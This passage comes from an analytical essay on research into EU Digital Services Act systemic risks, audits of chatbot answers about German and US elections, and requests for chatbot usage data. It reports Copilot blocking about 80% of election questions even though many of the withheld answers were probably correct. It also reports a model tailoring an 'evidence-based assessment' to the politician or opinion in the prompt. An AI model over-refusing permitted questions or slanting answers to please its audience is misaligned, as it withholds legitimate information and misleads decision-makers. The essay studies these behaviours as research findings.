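His criticism of enforcement was more practical. He praised Commission officials for seeking out researchers, including academics with new work, but said researchers had to rely on press releases, large roundtables with little room for dialogue, and occasional contacts open to only a few. Many academics did not know how to reach the Commission. Civil society groups found it easier to submit evidence but did not know how officials used it. Marsh suggested smaller discussions on specific topics, with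 vetted participants where the information was confidential, and open calls for experts like those under the AI Act.

Marsh accepted that too much transparency has risks. Participants at the March workshop said, for example, that publishing too much too early could damage a case that officials are still building, as it can in competition law. His proposal for confidential discussions would partly reduce this risk, although it would favour the researchers whom the Commission lets in.

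### Common measures and the politics of risk

In January 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), one of Marsh's earlier employers or clients, argued for more structure in research on risks. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) proposed organising research by the severity and likelihood of a risk. It divides severity into scale, scope and "remediability", meaning how far the harm can be prevented or corrected. Likelihood depends on the platform's features and history, and on outside conditions such as an election.

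Their best argument is that regulators can do little with studies that nobody can compare. Their example is algorithms that promote some political content more than other content. One study found that YouTube's recommendations in the United States leaned left in the winter of 2022–23, and another found a skew towards far-right content during two weeks in early 2019. The studies used different methods and periods, so they cannot be combined into a finding about YouTube. A shared structure would show regulators which questions each study answers and where evidence is missing.

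This is closer to Marsh's view than it may sound. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues cite his 2024 study, set no thresholds, and insist that no single metric can show that a risk is systemic. Two of them, Alexander Hohlfeld and Martin Degeling, had contributed to that study, so the two works are not fully independent. Their framework could be used to organize the collection in Marsh and Loi's research track.

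Marsh's warning about metrics applies to the framework. The data that companies usually share lack much of what it needs, such as how many people saw a post or who they were. ISD received such limited data through one secure access system that it could not use them for the planned research. Studies may therefore focus on whatever data are available. Basic terms are also hard to define. The report's glossary defines scale as intensity regardless of how many people are affected, but its summary of the framework includes how widespread an effect is as part of scale.

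The same report mentions a more serious objection to keeping the concept broad. Some researchers warn that a vague definition gives companies and the Commission too much discretion over speech, although any restriction on speech should have a clear basis in law. Companies might then remove too much content to be safe. The case for a tighter definition is stronger on this point, because Marsh and Loi's compliance track would make decisions easier to follow and challenge but would not tell companies or their users in advance what the law requires.

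Rachel Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (2025) maps the groups with a stake in the problem. Griffin notes that the law's broad and ambiguous topics could cover a huge range of policy issues, yet there is a strong consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk. The Commission's first guidelines on reducing such risks dealt with election interference, and a code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct under the DSA in February 2025. If terms like "civic discourse" depend on values, deciding which risks come first is a political choice that better measurement will not settle.

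Marsh's papers partly address this. In 2024 he wrote that researchers are not "neutral" conduits of information, because their own views of risk shape what they study. In his submission to the EU, he warned that researchers might concentrate too much on prominent topics such as social media during elections. The dual-track proposal would also let outsiders dispute a company's view of a risk. It does less about unequal resources, since a group without the money or data for research would have little to add to the collection.

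### The EU's first report

The Board published its first report on systemic risks in late 2025. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues note that it planned to strengthen its engagement with outside groups, including researchers, in 2026. Marsh had asked for this, as had others. Neither the Board's report nor the Commission's July 2025 rules on sharing data with researchers contains evidence that the Board or the Commission adopted the dual-track proposal.

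The report also seems to have fallen short of the role Marsh and Loi wanted for the Board, which included judging the quality of methods. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), Ann-Kathrin Watolla called the report largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs" that failed to deliver the law's risk-based approach. Watolla, of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, was another contributor to Marsh's 2024 study. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit*, which offers a decision tree for assessing effects on fundamental rights, still described the literature on methods for complying with the DSA as underdeveloped.

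## Tests of election chatbots and requests for data on their use

In *10 Questions about AI and elections*, Clara Helming, AlgorithmWatch's senior policy manager, and Marsh (2024) called the widespread alarm about AI's possible effects on that year's elections "somewhat overblown". They saw very little evidence that manipulated content, whether or not AI had produced it, had changed an election's outcome. As Marsh had done before, they objected to portraying voters as easily fooled. They worried more about sexual deepfakes of women, harassment that drives people out of politics, the power of a few technology companies, and recommender systems that reward outrage.

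Helming and Marsh wrote that voters should not use chatbots to find information about elections, because the companies could not stop the chatbots from making up false claims. But they also wrote that wrong answers affect "individual users more than entire voting populations". Whether that is true depends on how many voters ask chatbots about elections and what they ask, which Marsh spent much of the next two years trying to find out.

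### The 2024 state elections

AlgorithmWatch tested what chatbots told people about the September 2024 elections in three eastern German states, Thuringia and Saxony (1 September) and Brandenburg (22 September). CASM Technology, a firm Marsh had worked with before, provided technical help. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) gave interim results from 512 prompts and 107,021 answers. By the end of September, the team had used 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, and collected 598,717 responses, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*. The full results are in the 32-page report *Analysing chatbots during the German state elections 2024* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024).

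A program asked the models the questions several times a day, in many different wordings. This let the team see whether mistakes recurred, and they often did. The interim study sorted answers into refusals, answers that were inaccurate, incomplete, biased or harmful, and answers that came with a caution. An accurate answer could also come with a caution. Harmful answers included invented scandals about candidates.

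| Model in 2024 | How the team reached it | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Public chatbot | About 5–10% of the questions it answered |
| Google Gemini | Developer interface | 45% before the first two elections, 60% before Brandenburg's |
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Developer interface | About 30% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Developer interface | About 14% |

The companies have since replaced all four models. Even in 2024, the rates did not rank the chatbots by what voters saw, because the test questions went through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program query a model without the public website and some of its safeguards. Google objected that it could not reproduce the Gemini answers in its app or browser version, where its own tests showed that election questions were blocked. AlgorithmWatch agreed that the public Gemini chatbot was "extremely effective" at blocking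 them. Gemini's rate, the worst in the study, therefore describes answers that hardly any voter would have received. AlgorithmWatch still had reason to ask why the API lacked the same safeguards, because Google was building Gemini into other products, such as search.

The GPT models gave outdated information and did not always flag it. Several models extrapolated from very little information, especially about the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a new party, for which they invented names. They also merged candidates with other people of the same name. All the models reliably rebutted calls for violence against politicians.

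AlgorithmWatch sent its findings on the first two elections to the companies, then used Brandenburg's election to check whether the chatbots' answers had changed. Only Microsoft's Copilot had changed, blocking about 80% of questions, up from about 35% in August. AlgorithmWatch credits this increase to its research. The timing supports that, though Microsoft had already said in August that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems. For some prompts about parties or candidates, Copilot still refused only 2% of the time. Blocking is also a crude remedy, because Copilot made clear errors in at most a tenth of its answers and gave links in 93% of them, so many of the answers it withheld may well have been right.

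### What Microsoft disclosed

During the study, the team kept asking whether its prompts resembled what voters discuss with chatbots. It asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain German election terms appeared in prompts to their chatbots. Marsh explains in *We Need Google Trends for AI* (2026) that the team modelled the request on Article 40(4) of the DSA, the route to internal company data. That route was not yet fully open, so the team had to rely on the companies' goodwill and on appeals to the EU's election guidelines.

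Microsoft supplied monthly prompt counts for specific keywords, with extra figures for the four days around each election. The monthly counts were 2,000 to 4,000 prompts per state in August and more than 6,000 in September.

AlgorithmWatch said that it could not tell whether this rise came from people informing their vote or following the outcome. Two of the three states voted on 1 September, so almost all of their September prompts came on or after polling day, when people wanted to know who had won. The four-day windows have the same problem because they include both the last days of the campaign and the results. The keyword counts also don't show what people asked. Microsoft's reply left little room for a second, better request, and AlgorithmWatch said that the team mostly had "one shot".

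Marsh's team made a similar request for the February 2025 federal election. This time, many more prompts named the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) than other parties. The counts did not show whether the people asking were supporters, opponents or readers of the news.

Google expressed interest, but Marsh considers those discussions less valuable than even the limited data from Microsoft. AlgorithmWatch said Microsoft was the only company that had worked with it, and reported no usage figures from Google or OpenAI. OpenAI had not replied to AlgorithmWatch's request for comment on the August results.

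Microsoft deserves credit for its openness, but its chatbot, Copilot, may have been the least important of the three. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, an analysis by the marketing data firm Evertune, found that ChatGPT received 70–85% of prompts about the parties or the election before the 2026 US midterms, while Copilot and Perplexity together received a tiny fraction. If Germans' habits were at all similar, Microsoft's counts covered a small share of their chatbot use about the election.

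### Prompts from ministers and officials

Marsh met the same obstacle when he studied governments instead of voters. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), he and Michele Loi ask what happens when politicians and officials use chatbots to summarise a policy area or think through a proposal. They open with the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd numbers fitted a formula that several chatbots would suggest, though they call that case "admittedly unprovable". They are concerned about answers that are accurate but slanted, which an official who checks only the facts would accept. They do not claim that officials hand their decisions over to chatbots.

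Marsh and Loi sent freedom of information requests in Germany to find out what ministers ask chatbots. The Digital Ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official function. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. Marsh and Loi found it hard to see how a minister's thinking could fall outside his job. In Britain, *New Scientist* had obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, including one about which podcasts to appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

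The researchers had no real prompts, so they wrote ones they thought officials might use and ran small tests through APIs. In one test, a model drafted replies to two emails about AI regulation. It wrote to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, that the evidence better supported caution about regulation. It stated medium confidence both times.

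Marsh and Loi attribute the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also stated different opinions. Esken's email said the office supported strong rules, while Merz's said it was worried about them. The model may have matched its answer to the stated opinion rather than to the name. That fault is more familiar, but it would still be a fault in something labelled an "evidence-based assessment".

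The second test was better controlled because only the source changed. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Marsh and Loi call this "coherence bias" and point out that many people would reason the other way, since an argument that has convinced its usual opponents may be a good one. There was some reason to doubt that the foundation had written the passage, but that doubt should not have lowered the argument's rating. Marsh and Loi ran too few tests to say how common either effect is, and they report that some similar changes made no difference.

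In July, Loi, Marsh and Helming (2026) published *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots & demokratische Entscheidungsträger\*innen*, a practical German guide for decision-makers. They ask teams to treat each chatbot answer as a draft that contains choices the team did not make, to record how they challenged or accepted it, and to discuss their experience together. Under the guide, one named person is responsible for using the chatbot and another checks the work. Loi, Marsh and Helming also recommend a "swap test", in which the user repeats a prompt for a different audience and checks whether the recommendations change.

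This is more specific than the usual instruction to keep a "human in the loop", which an official can satisfy by skimming a text and approving it. It also takes time, and the guide leaves open the April article's question of whether documentation changes behaviour or "just create[s] paperwork". According to a footnote in the guide, requests about ministries' use of AI had gone unanswered, but the April article quotes one ministry's reply and mentions another's, so the footnote may refer to later requests.

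### Audits before the 2026 US midterms

By 2026 many more organisations were auditing chatbots, and the models they tested were much better. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports ISD's June tests of six models, which collected 2,400 responses to questions in English and Spanish about voting in ten US states. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were basically right but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

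Every model gave worse answers in Spanish, and only 55% of those answers were accurate and complete. The models mostly rejected the false claims in misleading questions about topics such as voting machines, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

ISD also counted omissions as failures, so OpenAI's models have probably improved more than a comparison with GPT-4o's 14% error rate suggests. But the two studies covered different elections and used different questions, and ISD had turned on web search. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, so its results are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

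Other audits produced quite different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in which 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Much of the difference between audits must come from which questions were asked and what counted as an error.

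Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). Google had given AlgorithmWatch a similar reply two years earlier. This time the nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the website. ISD used APIs for five of its six models and acknowledges that voters might see different answers. It also asked every question without chat history, which real users have. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports on a test that compared ChatGPT with its memory on and off. The answers differed significantly in structure, although ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

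A chatbot's error rate also means little unless we know what the voter would have read instead. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots exposed users to false stories spread by foreign states less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the search results. These findings make Helming and Marsh's advice to avoid chatbots altogether harder to defend, at least for that kind of question, though the ISD results are a good reason to check a registration deadline with the state.

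### "Google Trends for AI"

None of these audits shows how much harm the errors do. In his September 2026 article, Marsh argues that a dangerous answer has little effect on society if nobody is likely to ask the question, while an answer that goes wrong 1% of the time could be a high risk if millions of people ask for it.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that is asked 5 million questions and fails on 1% of them gives 50,000 bad answers. If it also fails half the time on a question asked 100 times, that adds 50. In an audit, the second problem would look fifty times worse, although the first produces a thousand times as many bad answers. It would still take separate evidence to show how serious each mistake is and whether anyone acts on it.

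Usage data would also improve the audits, because researchers could test the topics and phrasings that people commonly use. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW on how people use chatbots for political information, notes that earlier research relied almost entirely on idealised prompts.

Marsh proposes that AI companies provide something like Google Trends, the free tool that shows how interest in search terms changes. He wants current data on how people seek information with AI, "in enough detail to quantify trends while also preserving user privacy". According to the OECD's methodological note *Google Trends Data*, Google protects users by taking a sample of searches, making it anonymous, sorting it by topic and combining it into totals. A researcher can see that interest in a topic rose in one region in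 one week, but not who searched for it.

Prompts are harder to protect than searches because people tell chatbots much more about themselves. Anonymising a long message about an illness or a divorce may not hide who wrote it. A tool for AI would therefore have to publish topics or common phrases rather than messages, and leave out anything that only a few people had asked. This is feasible, since Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025), on 37.5 million Copilot conversations, states that its system extracts only a summary of each conversation, from which the company learns the topic and intent.

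Google Trends gives only relative volumes, a limit that Marsh had worked around in government. If the companies published data in the same form, readers could tell that questions about postal voting had doubled, but not whether they had gone from 50 to 100 or from 2 million to 4 million. Marsh's argument about risk depends on that difference, so the companies would need to publish rough totals as well.

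AI companies already publish a good deal of data on how their chatbots are used. OpenAI updates its Signals data on ChatGPT every month, Anthropic has an Economic Index and Google has reported on a dataset called ATLAS. Marsh objects that the companies still control what is reported, and that much of the focus is on work and the economy. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of company safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Marsh is also not satisfied when companies invite in outside researchers, as OpenAI did with researchers at Harvard and Duke. Research partnerships with social media companies had already raised concerns about "independence by permission", where the company decides who may study it and on what terms.

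His complaint about breadth applies more to some of the releases than to others. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* one finding from Signals, that about one in five consumer messages is now a request for information, which is far too general for a study of an election. But Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data from April and May to isolate political conversations state by state, and compared states that held primaries in May with those that did not. This is close to what Marsh wanted for Thuringia and Saxony. Free Systems found Google's report too coarse for the same purpose. Marsh's point about control still holds for Anthropic's data, because Anthropic chose the months and the level of detail.

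The companies have a serious case for keeping control of data on chatbot use. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology wants to close the "use case information gap", but accepts that sharing chat logs raises serious concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Sharing only totals would ease the privacy concern more than the one about trade secrets, since the popularity of each use is commercially valuable. Fishkin (2026), who writes for marketers who want their brands to appear in chatbots' answers, also complains in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* that AI tools have nothing like Google Trends. Propagandists could use such a tool in the same way. ISD's earlier research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting topics with few reliable sources, and a public list of popular questions would help them choose which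 topics to target.

Volunteers can supply data on chatbot use without the companies' involvement, but Marsh considers the existing panels far too small and unrepresentative compared with company data. This was true of WildChat, a collection of donated conversations, but newer panels are better. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Its public tools track subjects over time without displaying any conversations. This is already a modest version of what Marsh asked for, but it covers only American users of ChatGPT, so it would not help with an election in Brandenburg. People who agree to share their chats may also ask different things from people who refuse.

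### Chatbots and data access under the DSA

The DSA has no separate category for chatbots. Its heaviest duties apply to a chatbot that is part of a very large platform or search engine, or that the Commission designates as one in its own right. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Democracy Reporting International's test of chatbots before the 2025 German election, says the Commission's election guidelines under the DSA identified generative AI, and by extension chatbots, as a systemic risk to civic discourse and elections. Democracy Reporting International noted in an earlier test that the Commission asked some designated services in 2024 what they were doing about false answers from generative AI.

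Researchers have had uneven success in using their right to data. In February 2025, Democracy Reporting International and the Society for Civil Rights sued X in Berlin for data on posts' reach, likes and shares. The groups said X had refused access that other platforms had granted, according to Reuters' *German activists sue X demanding election influence data* (2025). The Commission's rules for internal data followed that July, but ISD was still reporting unusable data in January 2026.

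Data on chatbot use is harder to get than data on X. Prompts are private, unlike posts, so researchers can request data only by the longer route, through a national regulator, and only for very large services. Microsoft provided its counts for 2024 outside both routes and was not obliged to do so.
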